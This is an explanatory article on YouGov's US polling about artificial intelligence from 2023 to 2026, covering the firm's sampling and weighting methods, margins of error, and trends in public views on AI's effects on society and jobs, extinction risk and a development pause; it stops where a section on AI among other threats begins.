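# YouGov's US Polling on Artificial Intelligence, 2023–2025

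## How YouGov asks Americans about AI

YouGov is a polling company that interviews people online. According to its *Methodology* page, it began doing so in the United Kingdom in 2000 and expanded to the United States in 2006. Since early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, YouGov has asked Americans how often they use artificial intelligence, how much they trust it, how they expect it to affect society and jobs, whether it needs more regulation, and whether they fear it will end the human race. The firm also sells research to clients, who decide whether to publish it, but most of the AI results come from surveys that its own editorial staff run for the public. The staff repeat several questions in the same words every few months, so readers can follow the answers over time.

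### Where the results appear

Most people will see these polls through articles on YouGov's website, which report only some of the results. In its article on the poll of March 5–7, 2025, YouGov compared the answers with those from the previous December and reported separately on people who use AI tools at least weekly. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the PDF table for that poll, gives the wording of each published question, every answer option, and crosstabs, which break the answers down by gender, age, race, party, 2024 vote, family income and region. It doesn't include the comparison with December or the split by weekly use. Figures in the article and the table can differ by a point. The article puts the share expecting positive effects on society at 30%, while the two positive answers in the table, 6% and 23%, add up to 29%, presumably because YouGov added the shares before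 rounding.

YouGov also runs one-day polls of a few questions, called Daily Questions. One of these, YouGov's *If you allowed an AI chatbot to help make your decisions* (2024), is a single question that 5,007 adults answered on November 21, 2024. Visitors to the website can also answer Daily Questions and see a running count, but YouGov leaves their answers out of the final figures. The 2026 version of YouGov's *Methodology* says that an open poll can attract people who already care about the subject, which would skew the count.

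A tracker repeats one question on a schedule, and each round is called a wave. Twice a year, for its *Robot intelligence* tracker, YouGov asks between 1,001 and 1,085 adults to choose the one statement they most agree with. YouGov draws its trackers' trend lines with LOESS, a smoothing method that fits a curve through neighboring waves to reduce chance movements, so the line may not pass through the figure for a given wave.

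The weekly poll that YouGov conducts with *The Economist* covers the news more broadly. YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,528 adult citizens for the July 4–7, 2025, edition. The poll sometimes includes questions about AI, as in March 2026, when YouGov (2026) asked about the military's use of AI tools. YouGov also writes about AI for business readers, drawing for example on a survey of 1,287 adults on December 4, 2025, that focused on trust in AI by industry and by task.

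### One poll from start to finish

YouGov drew respondents for its August 8–11, 2025 poll from its opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take its surveys. Any adult living in the United States can join, and YouGov recruits through advertising and partner websites. New members give their age, education, voting history and similar facts. Members earn points for each survey. According to YouGov's *About our panel*, a short, simple survey earns 500 to 1,000 points and Americans can cash out at 25,000, so a member who takes only short surveys needs to complete 25 to 50 of them to cash out.

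For its August poll, YouGov sought the opinions of adult citizens. It uses government data and other sources to determine the makeup of such a population, then invites panelists who match it as a group. Panelists can decline an invitation, but they cannot join this kind of poll without one. When more panelists fit than YouGov needs, it considers how recently each has taken a survey and how often each responds.

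A more exact version of this procedure is sample matching, which YouGov (2026) divides into two stages. The firm first draws a true random sample from the target population. For each person in that sample, it then finds one or more panelists who are similar on a large set of variables, and interviews the panelists instead.

In August, 1,122 people completed the survey online. YouGov removes respondents who rush through a questionnaire, contradict themselves or keep giving the same answer to similar questions. The published table, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains seven numbered questions on AI, three of them long grids. YouGov did not report 63 other questions, according to a note at the end, so the AI questions were part of a much longer questionnaire.

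YouGov then weighted the responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matched the population on gender, age, race, education, voter registration, turnout and vote in 2020, vote in 2024, and party. In the crosstabs for the first question, 467 respondents had voted for Kamala Harris and 377 for Donald Trump, while the weighting target was 48% Harris and 50% Trump. The average Trump voter therefore had to count about 1.3 times as much as the average Harris voter. For party, YouGov used the answer each panelist had given around November 8, 2024. Someone who has since stopped identifying as a Republican still counts toward the Republican target, so the share of the sample that currently identifies with each party can still change.

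Respondents' weights range from 0.052 to 6.269, with a mean of one, so the most heavily weighted respondent counts about 120 times as much as the least. In the crosstabs, YouGov prints an asterisk instead of a percentage when a group is too small. The cutoff seems to be about 100 people, because in the 2024 and 2025 tables, columns with 102 and 109 respondents show percentages and a column with 88 does not.

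### The margin of error

The August table has a margin of error of ±3.9 points. This is the range within which sampling chance alone would usually move a result, at 95% confidence. For a share *p* and a sample of *n* people, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) × *d* / *n* )

where *d* is the design effect, the penalty for uneven weights. A result that leans heavily on a few people swings with those few, so weighting costs precision. The usual approximation is

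*d* = 1 + (standard deviation of the weights ÷ their mean)²

In August the weights had a standard deviation of 0.891 and a mean of one, which gives *d* = 1 + 0.891² ≈ 1.79. Pollsters set *p* at 0.5, the value that makes the margin largest, so that *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25. Then

1.96 × √(0.25 × 1.79 / 1,122) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 points

as published. With equal weights the margin would have been 2.9 points. Put differently, the 1,122 interviews carry about as much information as 625 equally weighted ones. The published margin is also a ceiling: for an answer that 10% of people choose, the same formula gives 2.4 points.

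The penalty varies from poll to poll. YouGov's *AI and Employment* (2024) had 1,066 respondents, only 56 fewer than the August poll, but its weights had a standard deviation of 1.031 and its margin was ±4.3. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) had 2,000 respondents and much more even weights, with a standard deviation of 0.627, and its margin was ±2.6. YouGov's rule of thumb that going from 1,000 to 2,000 people cuts the margin from about 4 points to 2 or 2.5 is a little optimistic, because sample size alone would cut it only to 2.8.

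Much of the interest in these polls lies in subgroups, and there the margins are far wider. The August poll included 285 people under 30. Assuming the same design effect, their margin is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 1.79 / 285) ≈ 0.078, or about 8 points

A gap between two groups is subject to sampling error in both. With 397 Democrats and 297 Republicans in the sample, a party gap has to reach about 10 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

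Each poll has its own error, so the margin for the difference between two polls is √(3.9² + 3.9²) ≈ 5.5 points. A four-point rise from one wave to the next is therefore compatible with no change in opinion. Long grids call for extra caution because more items mean more chances of a false positive. In August, YouGov asked about AI's future ability at 22 tasks. Even if opinion had not changed since the previous poll, about one of those tasks would be expected to show a "significant" change at the 95% level.

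YouGov put the society question (will the effects of AI on society be positive or negative?) to three separate samples within eight days in March 2024, which allows a check on this arithmetic. The total share answering "negative" was 42% in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 47% in the employment poll and 44% in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). Opinion probably didn't change that much in a week, and the formula allows for differences of this size. It does not easily account for the gap in "not sure" answers, which made up 13% in *Artificial Intelligence* and 7% in the employment poll, because the margin for that difference is about 3.5 points. In the published order, the society question came sixth in *Artificial Intelligence* and first in the other two polls. Its position may have affected the answers, but three polls are too few to tell.

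### What an opt-in panel can support

The margin-of-error formula is based on random sampling, but YouGov's panel was not randomly selected. For its own 2025 survey on AI, Pew Research Center (2025) used a panel that it recruits by drawing residential addresses at random, which gives nearly every American adult a chance of selection. Gallup grants that opt-in panels are fast, relatively cheap and good for reaching rare groups, but objects that no one knows the probability that a given person ends up in one, which is a key quantity in sampling and weighting. YouGov's margins are therefore valid only if its panelists answer roughly as other people of the same age, education, race, vote and so on would have answered.

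YouGov's weighted online samples may not accurately represent Americans' use of AI. YouGov puts internet access at over 95% of Americans, so leaving out people who are offline is less of a problem than differences among those online. Someone who answers web surveys for points may well take up a chatbot sooner than a neighbor of the same age and education. None of the weighting variables captures that difference, and YouGov acknowledges that weighting cannot account for characteristics it leaves out. Estimates of the level of AI use therefore warrant the most caution.

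Changes over time are more reliable. If the panel overrepresents keen users of technology by the same amount in every wave, subtracting one wave from another removes most of that bias. This holds only if YouGov's recruitment and weighting stay steady. Very rare answers are the least reliable, because 2% of the August sample is about 22 people, and a few careless responses missed by the quality checks can make up a good part of that group.

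### Breaks between the waves

YouGov's main PDF polls cover adult citizens, while the Daily Questions, the robot tracker and the December 2025 business survey cover all adults, including noncitizens. YouGov refers to both groups as "Americans" in its articles.

The weighting targets changed too. In June 2023 YouGov weighted party identification to 33% Democratic and 28% Republican. By March 2024 the targets were 33% and 31%. For the poll of November 27–December 3, 2024, YouGov changed them to 31% and 32% and added the 2024 presidential vote. The change in party targets during 2024 could have had only a small effect by itself. On a question where Democrats and Republicans differ by 20 points and everyone else falls in between, it moves the total by less than half a point. Adding the 2024 vote might have had a larger effect, but outsiders can't measure it because the published tables use only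 one set of weights. The demographic targets still come from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. This makes the polls easier to compare over time, but the population profile was six years old by 2025.

YouGov's description of its sampling changed over the same period. In tables up to March 2024, it describes sample matching against a random sample from the 2019 survey. From December 2024, YouGov states only that respondents were selected from the panel "to be representative of adult U.S. citizens", which could mean a new procedure or just a shorter note. Comparisons are most reliable among the polls from December 2024 to early August 2025, which share one weighting scheme.

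Changes in answer scales are the easiest break in a trend to overlook. In June 2023 YouGov asked about AI's overall effects on society in a list with the internet and smartphones, and without the future tense of the later society question. The poll of March 14–18, 2024 put both versions to the same respondents, and 36% answered negatively in the list version and 42% in the question about the future. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from August 14–16, offered "no real impact" as a middle option, asked separately about personal use and use for work or study, and added region to the weighting. The *Economist* poll of March 2026 used "entirely" and "mostly" positive or negative. None of these questions belongs on the same trend line as the later society question. YouGov's wording tests of April 2023 measure the effect of phrasing more directly, for the extinction question.

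### The main waves

The table lists the larger polls on AI from 2023 to 2025. The entries for April and June 2025 come from YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025) and an article by YouGov (2025). YouGov also asked workers about their jobs in July 2023 and August 2024. It continued the series in 2026, asking the society question in January (*Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026) and a question on feelings about AI in the spring (*AI*, 2026).

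| Dates | Sample | Margin (points) | Questions on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1–5, 2023 | 2,000 adult citizens | ±2.6 | Effects on society (list version); use; jobs; ability at 30 tasks; schools; AI images; extinction risk as a global priority; six-month pause |
| March 14–18, 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | ±3.9 | Knowledge; feelings; effects on society, own life, economy and ten sectors; use; jobs; schools; trust; regulation; AI smarter than people; extinction |
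| March 15–18, 2024 | 1,066 adult citizens | ±4.3 | Effects on society and own life; use by purpose and at work; own job and industry; effects on businesses |
| March 18–21, 2024 | 1,145 adult citizens | ±3.8 | Effects on society and own life; use; ability at 22 tasks in a decade; telling AI output from the real thing |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | about ±4 | Knowledge; feelings; effects on society, own life and economy; use; job loss; trust; regulation; extinction |
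| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | ±4 | Feelings; effects on society and own life; use; trust; regulation; AI smarter than people; 15 specific concerns; job loss; extinction |
| April 23–25, 2025 | 1,100 adult citizens | ±3.9 | Effects on society and own life; regulation; use by purpose and at work; jobs |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | about ±4 | Effects on society; specific concerns; trust; use by purpose; own job and industry; productivity; extinction |
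| August 8–11, 2025 | 1,122 adult citizens | ±3.9 | Effects on society and own life; use; ability at 10 tasks now and 22 in a decade; telling AI output from the real thing; AI therapists |
| August 14–16, 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | ±3.8 | Likeliest causes of extinction; understanding; benefits against drawbacks; impact on 17 areas of life; personal and work use; jobs |
| December 4, 2025 | 1,287 adults | not given | Weekly use; trust by industry and task; threat to humanity |

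## Expected effects on society and jobs

Between March 2024 and August 2025, YouGov asked eight samples of Americans its question about AI's effects on society. In seven of them, more people expected negative effects than positive ones. The exception was the poll of November 27–December 3, 2024, in which the two groups were about equal. The apparent trend depends largely on whether it starts from that poll.

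| Dates | Negative | Positive | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023* | 35% | – | – |
| August 2023* | 37% | 21% | −16 |
| March 14–18, 2024 | 42% | 27% | −15 |
| March 15–18, 2024 | 47% | 32% | −15 |
| March 18–21, 2024 | 44% | 29% | −15 |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 34% | 35% | +1 |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| April 23–25, 2025 | 41% | 36% | −5 |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 47% | 26% | −21 |
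| August 8–11, 2025 | 45% | 32% | −13 |

The balance is the positive share minus the negative share. An asterisk marks different wording. The June 2023 figure comes from the list version of the question. In August 2023, the scale in YouGov's *AI Technologies* ran from "entirely positive" to "entirely negative", and 27% chose the middle answer, "equally positive and negative".

Opinion barely moved between June 2023 and March 2024, from 35% to 36% on the list version of the question. YouGov's article on the first March 2024 poll misleadingly suggested a seven-point rise by comparing the 35% with that month's 42%, which came from a different wording.

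### Three polls within eight days

In all three March 2024 polls, the negative share exceeded the positive share by 15 points, though the negative share ranged from 42% to 47%. The polls differed in how many people took a side. YouGov's March 15–18 poll had the highest shares of both negative and positive answers and the lowest share of "not sure" answers.

An exact match is partly luck, because the balance has a wider margin of error than a single share. If *p*₊ is the positive share and *p*₋ the negative share, then

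margin = 1.96 × √( (*p*₊ + *p*₋ − (*p*₊ − *p*₋)²) × *d* / *n* )

which gives 6.4 points for the poll of March 14–18. Still, the balance is a useful second measure, because "not sure" answers to this question range from 6% to 13% across the polls and a rise in the negative share can simply mean that fewer people were unsure.

The most reliable baseline in the series comes from pooling the three polls, in which 44% of respondents expected negative effects, with a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points.

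### The "steady" increase

In its June 2025 article, YouGov wrote that the negative share "has steadily increased", from 34% in December to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June. The figures are right, and the 13-point rise is too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error for a difference between two of these polls is a little under 6 points. The seven-point rise from March to June also exceeds that margin.

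But the article leaves out March 2024. The negative share was already 47% in one of that month's polls, and the June 2025 share is three points above the pooled figure, within the 4.6-point margin for that comparison. Over the longer period, the negative share fell and then recovered. "Steadily" doesn't describe the positive answers either, which went from 35% to 30%, then up to 36% and down to 26%. As many people expected good effects in April 2025 as in December.

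The December fall from 44% to 34% is about twice what sampling chance would usually produce, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, though it may explain some. Other answers in the poll were also more favorable to AI. For example, 36% expected positive effects on the economy, up from 27% in YouGov's poll of March 14–18. But the same 1,110 people gave all these answers, so if the sample happened to include too many AI enthusiasts, that would have affected every question.

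Question order fits the evidence less well. When YouGov repeated the list version in December, the negative share had also fallen eight points from the March 14–18 poll, from 36% to 28%, while the positive share had risen from 26% to 36%. The placement of the society question is unlikely to have moved a separate question by the same amount. Negative views also fell among both older and younger adults. Among people 65 and older, 48% were negative in December, down from 56% or 57% in the two later March polls. Among younger adults, 31% were negative, down from roughly 41%.

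The new weighting, which added the 2024 presidential vote, is harder to rule out. YouGov kept it in the later polls, so it would have lowered the 2025 results too and can't by itself explain a temporary dip. It could still explain the December fall if opinion then worsened enough to hide its effect. The published figures fit both this explanation and a real but temporary softening of opinion. Under either one, Americans became more negative between December 2024 and the summer of 2025, but the two differ on whether Americans were any more negative that summer than in March 2024. YouGov could test which is right by weighting the December answers with both the old and new methods.

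### Party and age

Two larger shifts appear when the national figures are broken down by group. The table gives the negative share in each group for polls with full crosstabs. The row with an asterisk comes from a question about AI's impact on American society so far, which YouGov asked a week after its regular August poll.

| Dates | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
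| March 15–18, 2024 | 37% | 49% | 55% | 36% | 36% | 55% | 57% |
| March 18–21, 2024 | 35% | 46% | 53% | 29% | 38% | 51% | 56% |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 41% | 42% | 39% | 26% | 31% | 47% | 54% |
| April 23–25, 2025 | 43% | 47% | 33% | 34% | 41% | 45% | 43% |
| August 8–11, 2025 | 43% | 47% | 45% | 44% | 37% | 50% | 48% |
| August 14–16, 2025* | 44% | 45% | 43% | 48% | 37% | 45% | 46% |
| January 8–10, 2026 | 48% | 54% | 45% | 56% | 45% | 47% | 50% |

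In March 2024, Republicans were 18 points more negative than Democrats about AI's effects in two separate samples. The difference was almost certainly real, since the margin of error for such a gap is 10 or 11 points. YouGov had already found Republicans more negative than the population as a whole in August 2023. By March 2025 the gap had disappeared, with Democrats two points more negative than Republicans. This 20-point change since the poll of March 18–21, 2024 exceeds its margin of error of about 14 points.

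The parties have stayed close since, except in YouGov's April 2025 poll, in which Democrats were 10 points more negative. A gap of that size is about the largest that chance would usually produce. The parties were within two points of each other in both August polls and within three in January 2026.

Most of the change came from Republicans, whose negative share fell by about 15 points in a year. Weighting is an unlikely cause, because Republicans and Trump voters were equally negative in March 2025, at 39%, so changing the proportion of Trump voters among Republicans would hardly alter the Republican figure. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 may have made Republicans more comfortable with where AI was heading, but YouGov asked no questions that would test this. If the Republican shift had happened by December, it would have lowered the national negative share by four or five points,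 nearly half the fall to the December low.

Views within age groups changed later. Among adults under 30, the negative share rose from 26% in March 2025 to 44% in August. The margin of error is about 8 points for each figure and about 11 for the difference, so the 18-point rise is well outside it. The table's other results also support a rise, with 34% in April, 48% on a differently worded question in August, and 56% in YouGov's January 2026 poll. "Steadily increased" describes this group much better than the country as a whole.

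The apparent decline among people 65 and older, from 54% to 48%, is half its margin of error, and April's figure, 43%, was lower than August's. The safest reading is that older Americans stayed roughly where they were while younger ones caught up with them. Under-30s make up about a fifth of adult citizens, so their shift alone would account for three or four points of the five-point national rise between March and August.

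The comparison between under-30s in 2025 and those in 2024 is less clear. The two March 2024 polls with age crosstabs had only 112 and 149 respondents under 30, compared with about 280 in most later polls, and their results differ by seven points. The 44% in August is higher than both results, but not clearly higher than the 36% in the March 15–18 poll.

The gap between men and women also narrowed. In March 2024, women were 17 points more negative than men in one poll and 13 points more negative in another. The gap was two points, 46% to 44%, in YouGov's August 8–11 poll, but widened again to eight points in January.

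### Feelings and people's own lives

YouGov also asks people which of ten words describe their feelings about advances in AI, and they can choose as many as apply. The top two answers have been stable. "Cautious" came first with 54% in March 2024, 53% in December and 54% in March 2025, and "concerned" came second each time, with between 46% and 49%. The December low is barely visible in either word. "Skeptical" moved more, from 40% to 36% and then 44%. Its four-point rise from March 2024 to March 2025 is within the margin of error, though YouGov reported the eight-point rise since December as a sign of growing doubt.

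Older people are more cautious about AI than younger people and less impressed by it. In March 2025, 71% of people 65 and older felt cautious, compared with 39% of people under 30, and 12% were impressed, compared with 41% of people under 30.

People expect less harm to themselves than to society. The three March 2024 polls found 25% to 31% expecting positive effects on their own lives and 28% to 33% expecting negative ones. That split was nearly even, whereas negative answers led by 15 points on the society question. December was again the most favorable poll, at 33% positive and 22% negative. Positive and negative answers were 26% and 28% in March 2025, 36% and 26% in April, and 34% and 31% in August. Among under-30s, the share expecting negative effects on their own lives rose from 19% in March to 32% in August, when 39% expected positive effects. This group also became more pessimistic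 about the effects on the country.

The difference may be partly because many people don't expect AI to affect their own lives much. In spring 2026, 61% told YouGov that AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% said the same of their own lives.

Opinion also varies by area of society. In the poll of August 14–16, 2025, 43% said AI had had a positive impact on healthcare and medicine, and 23% said a negative one. For the convenience of daily life, 41% said positive and 24% negative. For news and the media, 17% said positive and 49% negative. Job security had the worst result of the 17 areas, with 12% positive and 58% negative.

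### Jobs

Concern about jobs is also lower when the questions are more personal. In March 2024, 57% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, 43% of workers expected this in their own industry, and 36% worried about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut. The three figures fall in the same order in every later poll that included all three questions.

| Dates | Fewer US jobs | Fewer jobs in own industry | Worried about own job, hours or pay |
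|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | – | – | 35% |
| March 2024 | 57% | 43% | 36% |
| August 2024 | – | 48% | 34% |
| December 2024 | – | – | 28% |
| April 2025 | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| June 2025 | – | 31% | 35% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 64% | 41% | 36% |

YouGov asked all the adult citizens in its samples the first question, but asked only workers the other two. Workers make up around half of each sample, roughly 500 people, so a difference between two polls on those questions has to reach about 8 points before it is unlikely to be chance.

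Workers' worry about their own jobs hardly changed in three years. The 28% recorded in December 2024 is the lowest figure, but the fall from August is within the margin of error. In June 2025, YouGov called this worry steady, citing its polls from July 2023, March 2024 and August 2024 but not December. For the society question in the same article, however, it used December as the starting point. The article therefore showed steady results for jobs and a rise for society, although both series dipped in December.

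The article also reported that the share of workers expecting fewer jobs in their own industries fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. A 17-point fall is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison skips April 2025, when the figure was 40%. It was back at 41% a year later. June therefore looks more like an outlier than a turning point. It would also be strange if workers had become so much less worried about their industries just as the balance on the society question reached its lowest point of 2024 and 2025.

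Personal worry is much lower than national worry because few people have seen AI take anyone's work. In December 2024, YouGov found that 13% of respondents knew someone, themselves included, who had lost a job or hours to AI, and 2% said it had happened to them. Among workers under 30, 38% were worried, compared with 25% of older workers. Worry was also higher about the future than the present. In the August 14–16 poll, 22% of workers were very or fairly worried about AI's impact on their current job, while 35% of people who had not retired were worried about their future career.

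Americans also expected AI to benefit employers more than workers. In YouGov's poll of March 15–18, 2024, 49% thought AI would increase business profits and 10% thought it would reduce them. For workers' pay, 8% expected an increase and 51% a decrease.

### Pew's results and the 2026 polls

Pew Research Center recruits its survey panel at random, while YouGov's respondents volunteer, so Pew's results are a useful check on YouGov's. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found that more adults, including younger ones, expect AI to have a negative impact on society than a positive one. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 40% expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one, according to a news summary, AInauten's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*. The balance of −24 is almost the same as the −23 in YouGov's January poll. Among 18-to-29-year-olds, 48% expected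 a negative impact, which supports YouGov's finding that young adults have become more negative about AI.

The two firms' results differ on how people expect AI to affect their own lives. Pew found that more adults expected a negative impact than a positive one, while YouGov's spring 2026 respondents were about evenly split, with 31% positive and 28% negative. Pew's question covered the next 20 years, according to its chart *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), and people may worry more when asked about a longer period. Too many keen technology users in YouGov's opt-in panel would produce the same difference. Pew's February figures can confirm the balance of opinion after 2024 and 2025, but not the ups and downs during those years.

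On YouGov's own question about AI's effects on society, 49% were negative and 26% positive in January 2026. By March 31–April 2 the figures were 46% and 31%, a balance of −15, the same as two years earlier. A longer comparison is less favorable to AI. The *Economist* poll in YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) found 47% negative and 16% positive, compared with 37% and 21% on a similar scale in August 2023.

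## Worry about human extinction and support for a pause

On April 3, 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults three questions about AI. On the last question, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46% were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth (19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned), 40% were not very or not at all concerned, and 13% were not sure. In the same poll, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed one.

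A sample of that size has a margin of error of less than one point, so any serious error in these figures would have to come from the panel or the questionnaire. The questionnaire had two weak points. People answered the extinction question after YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will* (2023), about AI becoming more intelligent than people, and a question about the pause. In the pause question, YouGov mentioned an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", but didn't mention anyone who disagreed.

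### The second April poll

After feedback on social media and from the press, YouGov ran another poll on April 7–11, this time of 1,000 people, and made these changes:

- It dropped the question about AI's intelligence and moved the pause question after the extinction questions.
- It began by asking how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or one million years, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause.
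- It asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and skipped the question about concern for anyone who answered "impossible". One in ten people did.
- It asked about eight other possible causes of extinction alongside AI.
- It sampled adult citizens instead of all adults.

The result was almost identical, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again 46% in total. YouGov noted that a poll by another firm, Conjointly, had produced similar results.

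This makes it unlikely that the letter or the question about AI's intelligence created most of the concern. Question order may still have had some effect, because YouGov changed five things at once and some of the effects may have canceled out. For example, removing the letter could have lowered concern, while asking about the end of humanity first could have raised it. The second sample was also small enough that the poll could easily have missed an order effect of three or four points. YouGov gave a margin of error of about 3 points, which is roughly right for 1,000 equally weighted people, but the weights were uneven, so the margin was probably closer to 4.

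### Support for a pause

YouGov randomly assigned each respondent to one of three wordings of the pause question. One had no arguments, one repeated the original text about the letter, and one added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened beneficial research. YouGov asked the version without arguments again in June.

| Dates (2023) | Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
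| April 3 | Letter only | 69% | 13% |
| April 7–11 | No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| April 7–11 | Letter only | 61% | 19% |
| April 7–11 | Letter and critics | 60% | 20% |
| June 1–5 | No arguments | 56% | 20% |

The majority for a pause did not depend on the one-sided wording. But each group in the experiment had only about 333 people, so a difference of less than 8 or 9 points between two groups could plausibly be due to chance. The letter may have added a few points of support that the experiment couldn't detect. The version with critics wasn't perfectly balanced, since it still began with the 1,000 technology leaders and didn't name their opponents.

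The original wording got 69% support on April 3 and 61% a few days later. This eight-point fall exceeds the comparison's margin of error of about 6 points, and it can't be due to wording. The letter was fresher news on April 3, which may have raised support. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because people in the second poll had just considered nuclear weapons and world war, which could have made AI seem less urgent.

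The June figure is the best estimate of support without prompting, because it comes from 2,000 people and nearly matches the April result for the same wording. In June, YouGov found that 63% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats favored a pause. Support also rose with age, from 47% of adults under 30 to 61% of people 65 and older. Both gaps are larger than sampling error. The age pattern is surprising because younger adults had been far more worried about extinction than older ones in April, which suggests that people who worried about AI did not necessarily want to stop its development.

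In June, YouGov also asked whether people agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence came from a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published a few days earlier. 55% agreed, 18% disagreed and 27% were not sure. Democrats and Republicans were within a point of each other, and older adults again agreed more often than younger ones, by 58% to 49%.

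### What "concerned" means

Neither April poll established whether people were concerned about AI causing human extinction because they thought it likely or because it would be terrible if it happened. In the second poll, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, close to the 46% who were concerned about it. But while 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to end humanity, only 42% were concerned about that.

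The question also has no time limit. In the same poll, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely that the human race would end within a decade, from any cause, and 51% thought it at least somewhat likely within the next thousand years. Some of the people concerned about AI may have been thinking of the distant future.

Naming a cause seems to raise concern by itself. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning any specific threat, and 43% were concerned. When it then asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were concerned. YouGov compared this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. A quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, so the threshold for answering "somewhat concerned" is low.

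The research organization Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults on April 14, 2023, partly to replicate YouGov's findings with different questions. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, while fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. It also estimated that 9% expected AI to cause human extinction within ten years, and that a higher share expected it within 50. These results are compatible with YouGov's 46%, because many people will express concern about extinction when a pollster raises it, even though few think about AI's dangers from day to day or expect a catastrophe soon. Some may have formed their opinion only when they read the question.

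### Concern from 2023 to 2026

These problems matter less for changes over time, because YouGov kept the wording of the extinction question the same.

| Dates | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023* | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| March 14–18, 2024 | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | – | – | 36% |
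| March 5–7, 2025 | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The asterisk marks the poll in which YouGov skipped people who thought extinction by AI impossible.

Concern clearly fell after April 2023. The total was seven points lower by March 2024 and ten points lower by December 2024, and the margin of error for either comparison is only about 4 points because the first sample was so large. The smaller declines from one poll to the next are less certain. The three-point drop between April and November 2023, when YouGov repeated the question to 1,989 adults, was about as large as chance would usually produce, and so was each later drop.

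Concern then rose again. YouGov reported the increase from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June as a change in opinion, but six points barely exceeds the margin of error of about 5.5, and rounding could account for the excess. The 2026 poll makes the evidence much stronger. Concern rose 7.5 points, from about 36.5% in the pooled December 2024 and March 2025 polls to 44% in the pooled June 2025 and 2026 polls, well outside the margin of about 4. By spring 2026, Americans were about as worried as they had been three years earlier.

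YouGov's new weighting, introduced in December 2024, can't explain the whole decline, because seven of the ten points came before it. Question order is an unlikely cause. In March 2024 YouGov asked about extinction directly after asking whether AI would become more intelligent than people, much as it had in the first April poll, and concern was still lower. Order could have added a little to the 2026 figure, because YouGov asked about extinction in that poll right after asking whether people trusted military leaders or AI more with decisions about deadly force.

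### Who worries

The table adds the "very" and "somewhat" concerned shares for each group, so its figures can be off by a point. The April 2023 figures are for the two age groups YouGov reported in its article.

| Dates | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7–11, 2023 | – | – | – | 60% | – | – | 30% |
| March 14–18, 2024 | 40% | 35% | 43% | 38% | 35% | 48% | 33% |
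| March 5–7, 2025 | 38% | 38% | 35% | 27% | 42% | 41% | 35% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 52% | 38% | 48% | 43% | 43% | 48% | 44% |

Democrats and Republicans were never more than four points apart, far less than the roughly 10 points needed to rule out chance. The gap was this small even in March 2024, when Republicans were much more negative than Democrats about AI's effects on society. From March 2025 to spring 2026, concern rose by 14 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans, and both increases exceed sampling error. Concern did not rise among independents, 22% of whom were not sure in 2026.

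In April 2023, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and older to be concerned about AI causing human extinction, partly because they were more worried about extinction of any kind (62% to 29%). But concern about nuclear weapons and world war did not differ by age, so younger adults weren't more concerned about every threat.

That age gap has since disappeared. Concern among under-30s fell from 60% to 38% within a year, a drop too large to be chance even in samples this small. It was 27% in March 2025 and 43% a year later, another change well outside the margin of error. The 27% may reflect an unusually optimistic sample, because the same 280 young adults were also unusually positive about AI's effects on society. Among people 65 and older, concern rose in each successive poll, and the total increase from 30% to 44% is probably more than chance.

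In 2023, people who used AI more were also more worried that it would end humanity. YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%. Using AI may make its risks easier to imagine, but age could explain part of the gap, since young adults were both more worried and more likely to use AI. In December 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents. Only about 130 people said they knew a great deal, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

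### AI among other threats

AI ranked fifth of the nine threats in the second April 2023 poll by the share of people at least somewhat concerned:

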